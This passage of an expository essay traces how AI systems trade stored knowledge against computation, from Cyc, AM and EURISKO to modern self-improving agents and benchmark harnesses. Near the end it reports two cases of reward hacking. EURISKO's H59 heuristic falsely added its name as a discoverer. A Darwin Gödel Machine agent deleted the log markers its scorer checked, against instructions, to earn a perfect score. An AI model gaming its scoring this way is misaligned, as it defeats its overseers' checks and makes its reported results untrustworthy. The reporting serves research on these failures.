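The higher scores did not come from more computation. The better harness cost less at every setting, though cost is an imperfect measure of computation because a provider may charge less for text it has already processed. The lower cost is also partly a result of success, since a model that solves a game quickly incurs no further cost on it. ARC Prize gives a fairer comparison for the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that both harnesses solved. On those, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

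The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. More reasoning added about 27 points in the Standard harness and only two in the Provider Adapter. The smaller gain does not show that good memory makes thinking unnecessary, because a score of 96.7 per cent leaves almost no room for improvement. Harder games might show a larger benefit from thinking.

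OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again on each turn from only its past moves and some brief notes. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with these findings.

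Both tests show the value of caching more clearly than the value of how information is arranged. The Provider Adapter gives the model no outside knowledge of the games, but it lets the model keep more of what it has already worked out, and condensing the record then determines which parts stay available. A test of arrangement alone would have to preserve the same information in both harnesses. OpenAI says both settings helped, but gives scores only for the two together. It also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so part of the gap may come from testing a model under conditions it wasn't trained for.

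Changing the model mattered at least as much as changing the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official harness and Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard one, a gain of 55 points, compared with 37 from changing Astra's harness. OpenAI changed both the knowledge and the training compute when it built the new model, so how much each contributed to the 55 points is unknown.

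## What computing, storage and knowledge cost, then and now

The best mix of stored knowledge and computation depends on what each costs. Lenat and colleagues advised storing results and acquiring knowledge faster, based on the prices of 1979. They thought processing cycles were scarce because of technology, since computers passed every step of a program through a single processor, and that knowledge was expensive to acquire because of culture, since people found it hard to express what they wanted a machine to do or to turn it into code. Storage seemed virtually limitless by comparison, and in a reasonable time a machine could process only a small fraction of what it stored.

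### Cheaper cycles, longer computations

The Cray-1, the fastest computer of the late 1970s, cost about $8 million and performed up to 160 million arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022 that many AI laboratories use, costs about $30,000 and performs about 34 trillion a second at the same precision. Without adjusting for inflation, a dollar buys almost 60 million times as many operations. Language models can use less precise arithmetic, which the H100 performs about 30 times as fast. Even so, with 60 million times as many operations, the earlier blind search, which has 30 options at each step, would get only about five steps further.

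The price of a fixed level of ability has recently fallen much faster than the price of hardware. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5 on a broad set of exam questions fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. ARC Prize reported a similar fall on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles. In December 2024 an unreleased OpenAI model scored 88 per cent at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent at $11.64.

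The cost of a task can rise while the price per token stays the same, because newer models often write far more tokens. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the testing company Artificial Analysis had spent $81 running seven benchmarks on one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and $1,485 on the next, which reasoned at length before answering. Anthropic charged the same price per token for both. More reasoning can also lower a task's cost, as it did for Astra in ARC Prize's Standard harness.

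Computing power is no longer scarce for the problems people worked on with computers in 1979, but it still limits work on today's hardest problems. Avoiding unnecessary computation still saves money, though a saving that justified weeks of a programmer's time in 1979 may now be worth less than a cent.

### Cheap disks and scarce fast memory

According to John McCallum's price lists, a gigabyte of disk storage cost about $200,000 in 1980, and a gigabyte of working memory cost more than $6 million. By 2024, a gigabyte of disk storage cost between one and two cents, and a gigabyte of memory cost two or three dollars. Both became millions of times cheaper, but memory went from about 30 times the price of disk storage to well over 100 times.

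This gap matters because a language model has to read its parameters from memory for every token it writes. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it takes 21 milliseconds to read 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.14 milliseconds, so with a single user the processor would spend more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for memory. Companies reduce this waste by using each reading of the parameters to answer many users at once. The computers of 1979 had a similar imbalance, since they could store far more than they could use at any moment.

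AI processors therefore need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, says a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. As the manufacturers moved production to it, ordinary memory became scarce too. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung was charging $239 for a 32-gigabyte module that had cost $149 in September. In December, Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. In January 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55 to 60 per cent in one quarter.

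The advice to store results now depends on where a system stores them. While a language model processes a conversation, it keeps intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, these take up about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 6.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 20,000 tokens. If the user pauses, the operator can keep the results or delete them and recompute them when the next message arrives. Keeping them is cheaper if the message comes within

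R/H hours,

where R is the cost of recomputing the results and H is the cost of keeping them for an hour.

Recomputing takes about seven seconds on an H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed. At a rent of $2 an hour, R is about 0.4 cents. The results occupy 8 per cent of the processor's 80 gigabytes, so if the operator could otherwise rent out that share, H is about 16 cents an hour and the limit is roughly 85 seconds. On a solid-state disk at 8 cents per gigabyte a month, H is 0.07 cents an hour and the limit is over five hours, ignoring the few seconds it takes to load the results. If computation became ten times cheaper and disks did not, the limit for disk storage would fall to about half an hour. The policy of 1979 can thus fail because memory is expensive or because computation is cheap.

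### Cyc's plan to enter common sense by hand

Lenat made the most determined attempt to overcome the third limit, the cost of acquiring knowledge. He expected a program to need broad knowledge as well as expertise, an idea he called the *Breadth Hypothesis* in the 1987 paper "On the Thresholds of Knowledge". According to this hypothesis, a program can behave intelligently in unexpected situations only if it can fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

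His project Cyc, which began in 1984, was meant to supply that breadth. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that machine learning and automatic language understanding had failed to scale up because they lacked a large base of knowledge to start from. They expected that people would have to enter that base by hand. After that, each new item would take less work, because staff could copy a similar entry and change the details, and the program could eventually do some of the editing by analogy.

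They began with a three-sentence encyclopedia article on coke, the fuel. The article said that coke is hard, grey and porous, and that industry uses it to extract metals from ores. Encoding it required entries for coke, the process that makes it, smelting, and dozens of other ideas that these entries used. The staff also tried to write down what the article left out because readers would already know it, such as why anybody turns coal into coke. Explaining that requires the idea that a product can be worth more than its ingredients.

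The plan included numbers for checking its progress. The staff would first encode one article of each of about 400 kinds, then the rest of a one-volume encyclopedia of some 30,000 articles. At a paragraph a day, that would take about 150 person-years. In 1985 a new article needed dozens of new common-sense entries, and they guessed that this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles. They wrote that they would have to rethink the entire project if they could not represent all the main kinds of knowledge after a few years.

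### What the effort produced

*Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Mannheim, gives another early estimate for Cyc, of 350 person-years and 250,000 rules. According to the same slides, Cyc had 21 million axioms and rules by June 2017 and had taken about 1,000 person-years and $120 million. Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the eventual totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

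Judging by these figures, the early estimate was wrong mainly about how much knowledge the system would need. At 2,000 working hours a year, it allowed 2.8 hours per rule, while Liu's totals work out at about eight minutes. But there were 120 times as many rules as estimated, so the total effort was almost six times the estimate. The comparison is rough because many of the later entries were probably simpler than the rules Lenat first had in mind.

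Better organisation greatly reduced this work. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example that no moose is a mouse. Cyc would have needed about 100 million such statements to cover the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. The staff instead connected Cyc to the biological classification and added one rule to assume that two groups do not overlap unless one belongs to the other. The 1985 plan relied on a large group of lightly trained workers, but Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their entries were less coherent.

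Using the knowledge turned out to be as hard as entering it. Cyc's staff wanted a logical language that could express almost anything people say, including statements about other people's beliefs. A general theorem prover can in principle draw conclusions from such statements, but it is extremely slow. Cyc therefore stores the same knowledge in several forms and has a specialised reasoner for each. One reasoner handles chains such as Austin being in Texas and Texas being in the United States. It stores every conclusion in advance, so Cyc can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. For 30 nested places, this means storing 435 pairs instead of 29 links.

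Cyc had 20 specialised reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When it was too slow in a new application, the staff asked human experts how they avoided a long chain of reasoning and often built another reasoner from the answer. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The staff switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

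Cyc's history counts against part of the strong hypothesis that Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed in 1987. They expected a standard evaluator to be able to apply knowledge of how to reason, but Cyc needed a growing collection of special algorithms and data structures. They were right that such knowledge matters, since Cyc's 1,100 reasoners largely consist of it.

Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc can produce arguments a hundred steps long in seconds and show where each fact came from. Cyc also found customers, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request in English and get a list of patients with the reasons for selecting each one. The project still required new entries in the knowledge base and a new interface.

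Cyc did not reach the "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge" that Lenat had forecast for the early years of this century. Liu finds no evidence that it ever showed general intelligence. Cycorp, which developed Cyc, was secretive, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the system's usefulness came from common sense and how much from the expert knowledge the company added for each customer.

### Smith's objection

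The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had argued early on that the plan was mistaken in principle. In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a review of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper, he objected that they went straight from broad intuitions about intelligence to the details of a program, skipping the theory in between, including an account of how a representation comes to be about anything. An encyclopedia has meaning for readers who already live among the things it describes, but a computer that stores the same sentences relies on its users to give them meaning. Smith also held that meaning depends on the situation and on what people are doing, so explicit statements cannot capture all of it.

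Cyc's staff had already run into this dependence on context. They first recorded the hardness of coke as "high", then found that this was true compared with coal but false compared with diamonds. The statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings had six possible meanings. For instance, the wings might be small compared with a metre stick, the bird's other parts or the wings of similar birds. The staff created a separate relation for each meaning.

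Lenat and Feigenbaum published a reply to Smith, but their main defence was already in the paper he had reviewed, where they described AI as an empirical inquiry in which researchers must test their ideas on large problems. On this view, researchers can start building a large knowledge base without a finished theory of meaning, and they will learn which difficulties matter by trying. Cyc also came to treat contexts as objects in their own right, so a statement could be true in one context but not in another. *Conciliating approaches to AI* (1990), a note to Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha among John McCarthy's files, calls Smith's criticism polemical but finds the different approaches largely compatible, partly because Cyc had changed.

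Other critics doubted that such repairs would be enough. *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* notes that the project spent most of its first five years on its ontology, the system of categories for everything it describes, and argues that this work had barely begun.

Cyc's record supports a practical version of Smith's objection. The staff could usually write down a distinction once they noticed it, but each one took paid work, and there were always more to add. The record does not support the stronger claim that a system must take part in the world before it can use such statements. Cyc drew useful conclusions without doing so, although people had chosen and interpreted the statements for it.

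### Learning from text

Language models get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes, so nobody has to enter each fact. Training the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on a trillion tokens takes about 29,000 processor-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed, or about $58,000 at $2 an hour.

At two bits per parameter, the model could hold 14 billion bits. If only 1 per cent of this capacity stores useful facts and each fact takes eight bits, the model holds about 17.5 million facts at a third of a cent each. By Liu's figures, each of Cyc's rules cost almost $7, or about 2,000 times as much.

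The two prices cover different things. Cyc's staff checked every entry by hand, and its reasoners can list the entries they used. A language model may learn a fact wrongly or fail to recall it, and usually cannot identify the source. The $58,000 also excludes the work of writing, collecting and cleaning the training text.

Cheaper acquisition has not reduced what laboratories spend. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Ben Cottier and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

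### The knowledge that is still expensive

Laboratories now pay the most for knowledge that is not in public text. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions, offered $500,000 in prizes to the experts who wrote them, an average of $200 per question. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each. Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade material for AI laboratories, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour.

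*Training environments* are simulated workplaces or software systems in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. Epoch AI's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) gives typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A task costs far more than one of Cyc's rules did, but a model can attempt it thousands of times and learn things that the task's author never wrote down.

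Experiments can cost even more. Thomas Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated the median cost of the main clinical trials behind new American drugs at $19 million each. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. The organisation that runs the American branch of the public archive of these structures estimates that replacing one would cost about $100,000 on average, which puts the whole training set at around $17 billion. Computation made this knowledge far more useful, but it could not have replaced the measurements.

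### When a rule pays for itself

These prices determine whether it is worth acquiring a particular piece of knowledge. Suppose a rule costs A dollars to acquire and saves *s* operations on each problem, and each operation costs *q* dollars. The rule pays for itself after

A/(qs) problems.

Let A be $1,000, or about 12 hours of an expert's time at Mercor's average rate. A Cray-1 running at top speed for five years would have performed an operation for about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ dollars, ignoring staff and electricity. An H100 at $2 an hour and 40 per cent of its top speed performs one for about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ dollars. The table shows how many problems it takes before the same $1,000 rule pays:

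| Operations saved per problem | At the Cray-1's price | At the H100's price |
|---|---|---|
| A billion (10⁹) | 3,100 | 720 billion |
| A trillion (10¹²) | 4 | 720 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 | 720 |
| 10²¹ | 1 | 1 |

In the 1970s, a rule that saved a billion operations per use was worth its cost in a program with a few thousand users. Today such a rule would be worth its cost in hardly any program, but one that saves 10²¹ operations still recovers its cost the first time someone uses it.

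A machine may also be able to learn the rule. If learning takes 10¹⁹ operations, it costs about $14 on the H100, much less than asking the expert. On the Cray-1 it would have cost $3.2 billion, so Lenat's decision to enter knowledge by hand was reasonable at 1984 prices, provided that the knowledge would be useful and that people could write it down. Even on the H100, if the machine also needs ten laboratory tests at $1,000 each, learning the rule costs more than $10,000, and asking the expert is cheaper.

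### Intelligence under permanent shortage

Shortages may come and go with prices, but the computer scientist Pei Wang deliberately makes them part of his definition of intelligence. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he defines it as the ability to adapt while working with "insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system must work with finite hardware, handle new tasks that can arrive at any time with their own deadlines, and accept information and problems that its designers did not anticipate.

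Most programs avoid at least one of these difficulties. If an algorithm takes three seconds, a user who can wait only two gets nothing, and one who waits longer than three gets no better answer. Wang wants the system to give a rough answer early and improve it while time remains. He also accepts that once somebody has an algorithm that solves a problem with the resources available, solving it takes computation but no longer takes intelligence. Many researchers dislike this consequence.

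In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They considered a limit on resources either superfluous or wrong as part of the definition. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argued, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that people would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

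The disagreement is partly about what to call intelligence, which no experiment can settle. Legg and Hutter's definition is suited to comparing what systems achieve, and Wang's to working out how to build one. But Wang also makes the substantive claim that a system with limited resources works in a fundamentally different way from an unlimited one, and need not come to resemble it as its resources grow.

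Cyc gives this claim some support. One language and one theorem prover would have been enough if time were unlimited, but to meet real deadlines Cyc needed many copies of its knowledge in different forms and a time limit for every reasoner. Decades of faster computers did not bring the theorem prover back into use.

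## Programs that reorganise their own knowledge

When Cyc was too slow for a new application, its staff worked out why and built a faster reasoner. In 1979 Lenat and colleagues had hoped that programs would do this kind of work on themselves. They proposed that a program record how people use it, look for patterns in the record, and change its data structures, rules and stored results to fit them.

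Their example is a program that simulates a hospital. Its first design tracks only the order of events, because the user's specification seems to need no more. If most questions turn out to be about exact times, the program should rebuild itself around a clock. They also suggested smaller adjustments. A program should compile functions that run often and rarely change, translating them into a form the machine can run faster. When a rule has several conditions, the program should first test the one that is most often false.

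To follow the last suggestion well, a program needs to record how long each test takes as well as how often it fails. Suppose each of two tests takes 1 millisecond, and the first fails 10 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. Running them in that order takes 1.9 milliseconds on average, and reversing them takes 1.1. But if the second test takes 20 milliseconds, the original order takes 19 and the reversed order takes 20.1, so a program that counted only failures would make itself slower by reversing them.

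Lenat and colleagues thought a complete record would take too much space and analysis, so they wanted designers to choose in advance which features the program should track, such as how often it calls each function. The program can then adapt only to the kinds of pattern its designers expected.

### New attributes from old ones

EURISKO, the program that stored the generalisations of "primes" in the earlier caching example, could also change the attributes it used to describe concepts. Lenat and his co-authors gave it four ways to build a new attribute from existing ones:

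- Repetition turns "parent" into "ancestor", a parent of a parent and so on.
- Union combines "father" and "mother" into "parent".
- Composition follows one attribute after another, so a first cousin is a child of a sibling of a parent.
- Difference removes one attribute's values from another's, so a remote ancestor is an ancestor who is not a parent.

A hundred attributes can be composed three at a time in a million ways, so EURISKO needed heuristics to decide which compositions were worth defining. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* gives one heuristic, which is to try splitting any attribute that has three times as many entries as the average. When EURISKO worked on computer chips, some devices had hundreds of entries under "parts". It replaced that attribute with separate ones for gates, wires and several kinds of region in the material, so that a rule about gates could access the gates directly.

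### What AM discovered and why it stopped

EURISKO grew out of AM, the program Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis. AM looked for interesting concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics, but did not prove anything. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) reports that AM started with 100 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics. It kept a list of small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, with reasons for doing each. It took the task with the best reasons, collected the heuristics that applied to that task's concept or to any more general one, and followed them. The heuristics could fill in facts, define new concepts or propose more tasks.

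*Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries* (Lenat and Harris, 1977) describes how AM reached the prime numbers. One of AM's heuristics is to study the inverse of an interesting operation. After some work on multiplication, AM used this heuristic to define "divisors of", which for 12 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Another heuristic is to look for inputs that produce extreme outputs, so AM collected the numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes. AM then found that the numbers with three divisors are all perfect squares, and that their square roots are the primes.

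In its longest run, which lasted a couple of hours, AM defined several hundred concepts, about half of them reasonable. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it began producing useless ideas, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat blamed a shortage of relevant heuristics. AM had defined twin primes from primes, primes from divisors, divisors from multiplication, multiplication from addition, and addition from the union of sets. It found specific heuristics only at that last step, and those were about sets.

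He later added a second explanation. AM stored each concept as a small program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by editing these programs. For example, it could generalise "set of sets" by replacing the word "set" with "list". Mathematical ideas tend to be short in Lisp, so small edits often produced other mathematical ideas. But as AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and most edits produced nonsense. A language with 20 symbols has 8,000 strings of three symbols and about 10 trillion strings of ten, so a program that edits without much guidance can find only short ideas.

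Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, identified another problem after partly rebuilding both programs. A discovery program can continue only if it can use the concepts it produces as raw material for more. AM got its numbers by replacing every item in a list with the same symbol, T, so that any list of three items became (T T T). The heuristic responsible searched for ways to ignore some of a list's structure, but these new lists had almost no structure left to ignore, and AM used the heuristic only once. Lenat himself recognised the lists of Ts as numbers and gave them that name.

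Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that Lenat had not made clear how his program AM worked, so other researchers could not build on it despite its impressive performance. In his thesis, Lenat paraphrased many rules in English, using phrases such as "frequently used" without saying how frequently. He had also merged some of the 243 heuristics when he wrote the code, leaving about 150 larger ones.

Lenat and Brown conceded much of this in their reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They also acknowledged that the code for apparently simple tests, such as whether two concepts are similar, contained a good deal of mathematical knowledge. This weakens AM as evidence that a list of explicit heuristics was enough for discovery, because some of its knowledge was in code that the thesis treated as a detail. To find out which parts mattered, somebody would have had to remove them one at a time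 and rerun AM. Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody did such follow-up studies.

### Heuristics that change heuristics

EURISKO was meant to overcome AM's shortage of heuristics by discovering new ones. At first, Lenat let AM's heuristics edit each other, and the results were terrible. Each heuristic had one block of code for its IF part and one for its THEN part, some longer than a page. Over six years, he split these blocks among many specialised attributes, such as one for conditions about available time and one for what to print at the end. The average block shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce useful heuristics. The rewriting added some knowledge about what each piece of code was for, but otherwise it organised the same knowledge better, which made it easier to improve.

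Lenat describes one sequence in detail:

1. A heuristic labelled H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic proposed generalising it.
2. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a slower one for whether it really was. EURISKO replaced AND with OR in the quick test.
3. The new version passed the quick test much more often but the slow test no more often, so it wasted time. EURISKO deleted it.
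4. EURISKO then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a condition, and another prohibited any generalisation of the quick test.
5. Because most of these were probably too strict, EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

This learning did not solve AM's original problem. In about 500 hours on set theory and number theory, EURISKO evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 as interesting, including 11 heuristics and seven kinds of attribute. But Lenat reported that it found no powerful new heuristics specific to either field. He suggested that mathematicians had already explored both fields too thoroughly, or that his representation was too rigid. EURISKO did better in chip design, where it found a compact device that computes two logical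 functions at once. Lenat eventually concluded that such programs would keep running out of ideas until they had broad common-sense knowledge, which led him to Cyc.

### Two tournament wins

EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, so a single ship has about 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a plausible first fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

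The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 large ships. In the first exchange of fire, EURISKO would lose 15 ships and the opponent five, and after four exchanges EURISKO would have 46 left and the opponent one. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. Many of its specific design rules had become useless, but a more general rule, to choose values near, but not at, the extremes, still worked.

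Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone. The program used 1,300 hours of computing, and every 12 hours or so he went through its results, removed heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He did not report how well he would have done with the same hours of simulated battles and a simpler program that varied the designs at random. He said that in another project, a simulation of biological evolution, random changes achieved almost nothing while changes guided by heuristics brought rapid progress, but he gave no figures.

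Many of the winning ideas were loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

EURISKO also exploited a loophole in its own scoring. It gave every heuristic a *worth* between 0 and 1,000, which increased when the heuristic contributed to valuable discoveries. H59, an early heuristic that EURISKO created, soon had a worth close to the maximum. Lenat found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO could have edited any safeguard in its ordinary code in the same way, so he made a small part of the program that the rest could not modify. EURISKO could in principle also modify the code that controlled its main loop, but Lenat wrote that its attempts always introduced bugs.

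### Notes that agents write for themselves

Language-model agents can now do something similar without changing any program code. In *ReasoningBank* (Siru Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges after each task whether the agent succeeded and writes up to three short strategies based on what went well or badly. Before the next task, the system uses embeddings to find the most similar past experience and gives the agent the strategies drawn from it.

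WebArena is a set of tasks on simulated websites. On its 187 shopping tasks, the agent, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time without notes and 49.7 per cent with notes on its past successes and failures. With notes from successes alone, the figure was 46.5 per cent, so the notes from failures helped too. When the system retrieved four past experiences instead of one, the success rate fell to 44.4 per cent, probably because the others were less relevant.

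The notes also take computation, since a model has to judge each attempt and write down what it learned. Ouyang and colleagues gave the agent without notes up to five attempts per task and had a model choose among them. Its success rate never rose above 42.2 per cent, which is lower than the agent with notes achieved in a single attempt. Judging and writing should take less computation than four further attempts at a long task, so most of the gain seems to remain when computation is equal. However, the gap is only 14 tasks, and chance could account for some of it. The notes also came from earlier tasks on the same site, so they may be less useful elsewhere.

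A program that repeatedly rewrites its notes can lose useful knowledge. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrote all its notes after each task. At one point, it condensed them from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had achieved with no notes. The paper's own system, ACE, keeps its notes as separate items. One model attempts the task, a second identifies what helped or hurt, and a third proposes small additions and corrections. Each item has counters for how often it was helpful or harmful, much like EURISKO's worth values.

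On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated phone apps, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek's V3.1 model from 42.4 to 59.4 per cent. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and tests the results, reached 46.4 per cent. ACE needed 75 per cent fewer practice attempts than GEPA, so its higher score did not come from more practice. However, the 17-point gain over the original agent is not a comparison at equal compute, because that agent had no practice or extra attempts.

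ACE depends on reliable feedback. On AppWorld, where it could learn from whether its code ran, it scored 57.2 per cent without being given the correct answers. When labelling figures in financial documents, learning during the test without correct answers reduced its accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. If the system misjudges its attempts, it can save the mistakes as advice.

### Skills written before any experience

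*SkillsBench* (Xiangyi Li and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files on 86 tasks in 11 fields, using programs to check the results. Seven combinations of model and agent software were run with no skills, with skills written by people, and, where possible, with skills the model wrote for itself. The skills written by people raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 4.5 points in software engineering and 51.9 in healthcare, where the models presumably knew less about the procedures. On 16 of 84 tasks, these skills made the results worse.

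Skills could also make up for model size. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model solved 27.7 per cent of the tasks with skills, while its much larger Opus 4.5 solved 22.0 per cent without them. But when the model wrote its own skills, its success rate was on average 1.3 percentage points lower than with no skills, even though it had used additional computation to write them.

This does not contradict the results for ReasoningBank. The model in *SkillsBench* wrote its skills before attempting the task, so it could only rearrange what it already knew, while ReasoningBank's notes also contained information from successes and failures on the websites. *SkillsBench* therefore shows that writing instructions in advance adds little by itself, but it does not test whether a model can write good skills after practice.

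### Agents that rewrite their own code

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* of Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) changes the program around a language model while leaving the model itself alone. It keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that this agent failed and proposes an improvement.
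3. The agent edits its own code to make the change.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. SWE-bench tasks involve fixing real software. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

Two controls help to explain the gain. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so the system could not benefit when later agents became better at editing code. This version reached 39 per cent. In the other, the system always built on the latest agent instead of choosing from an archive, and reached only 23 per cent. Keeping a variety of earlier versions therefore seems to have mattered more than improving the agent that makes the changes, though such expensive runs are hard to repeat often enough to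 rule out luck.

Part of the gain may also come from using more computation on each task. Some changes improved the tools for viewing and editing files, which is a matter of organisation, but others made the agent generate several solutions and choose the best. A fair test would give the first agent the same number of attempts, which neither control does.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wenyi Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for choosing which agent to modify. Each method used the same model, GPT-5 mini, and the same starting agent, which solved 40 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised this to 53.3 per cent in 1,231 processor-hours. The paper's own method, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, reached 56.7 per cent. That is only two more tasks, but it took 517 processor-hours, less than half as many.

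The best self-modified agent solved 61.4 per cent of the 500 tasks in a checked version of SWE-bench, up from 53.2 per cent for the starting agent. Using the same model, mini-SWE-agent, a human-written program of about 100 lines, scored 59.8 per cent on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Self-modification helped, but a simple human design achieved most of the same improvement over the starting agent.

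The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a case similar to H59. Zhang and colleagues asked it to reduce its language model's false claims of having run tests. The scoring program detected these claims by looking for certain markers in the agent's log. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to. The researchers discovered this by reading the change to the code.

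### Code for other problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), mostly improves programs other than itself. A person supplies a program and a way to score it. Gemini models propose changes, and the system scores the results and includes good versions as examples in later requests. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method had needed since 1969. It also made an operation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent.

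Novikov and colleagues tested how much AlphaEvolve's loop matters by removing parts of it on two kinds of problem. The system did worse when it always started from the original program, or when it used only a small language model. The amount of computation varies widely between problems, and scoring a single candidate can take about 100 processor-hours.

Other researchers have reproduced some of AlphaEvolve's results by trying far fewer programs. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Robert Lange, Yuki Imajuku and Edoardo Cetin (2025) worked on one of its geometry problems, which is to pack 26 circles into a square so that their radii have the largest possible sum. Their system slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's answer after trying only about 150 programs.

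In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal (2026) questioned how much evolution contributes by testing much simpler methods, such as repeatedly asking a model for a new program. These methods matched or beat more sophisticated systems on mathematical bounds, agent design and machine-learning competitions. On the mathematical problems, results depended more on how an expert set up the search and what knowledge the prompt contained than on the method of evolving programs. In agent design, small test sets often made a lucky design look like the best one, and simple majority voting did better than the designs selected this way.

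AlphaEvolve's successes, like EURISKO's tournament result, depend on human preparation. Lenat supplied the concepts, the first fleet and the simulator that made it possible for EURISKO to search the space. AlphaEvolve relies on people to choose a good representation and a scoring program without loopholes.

### Faster knowledge that is harder to change

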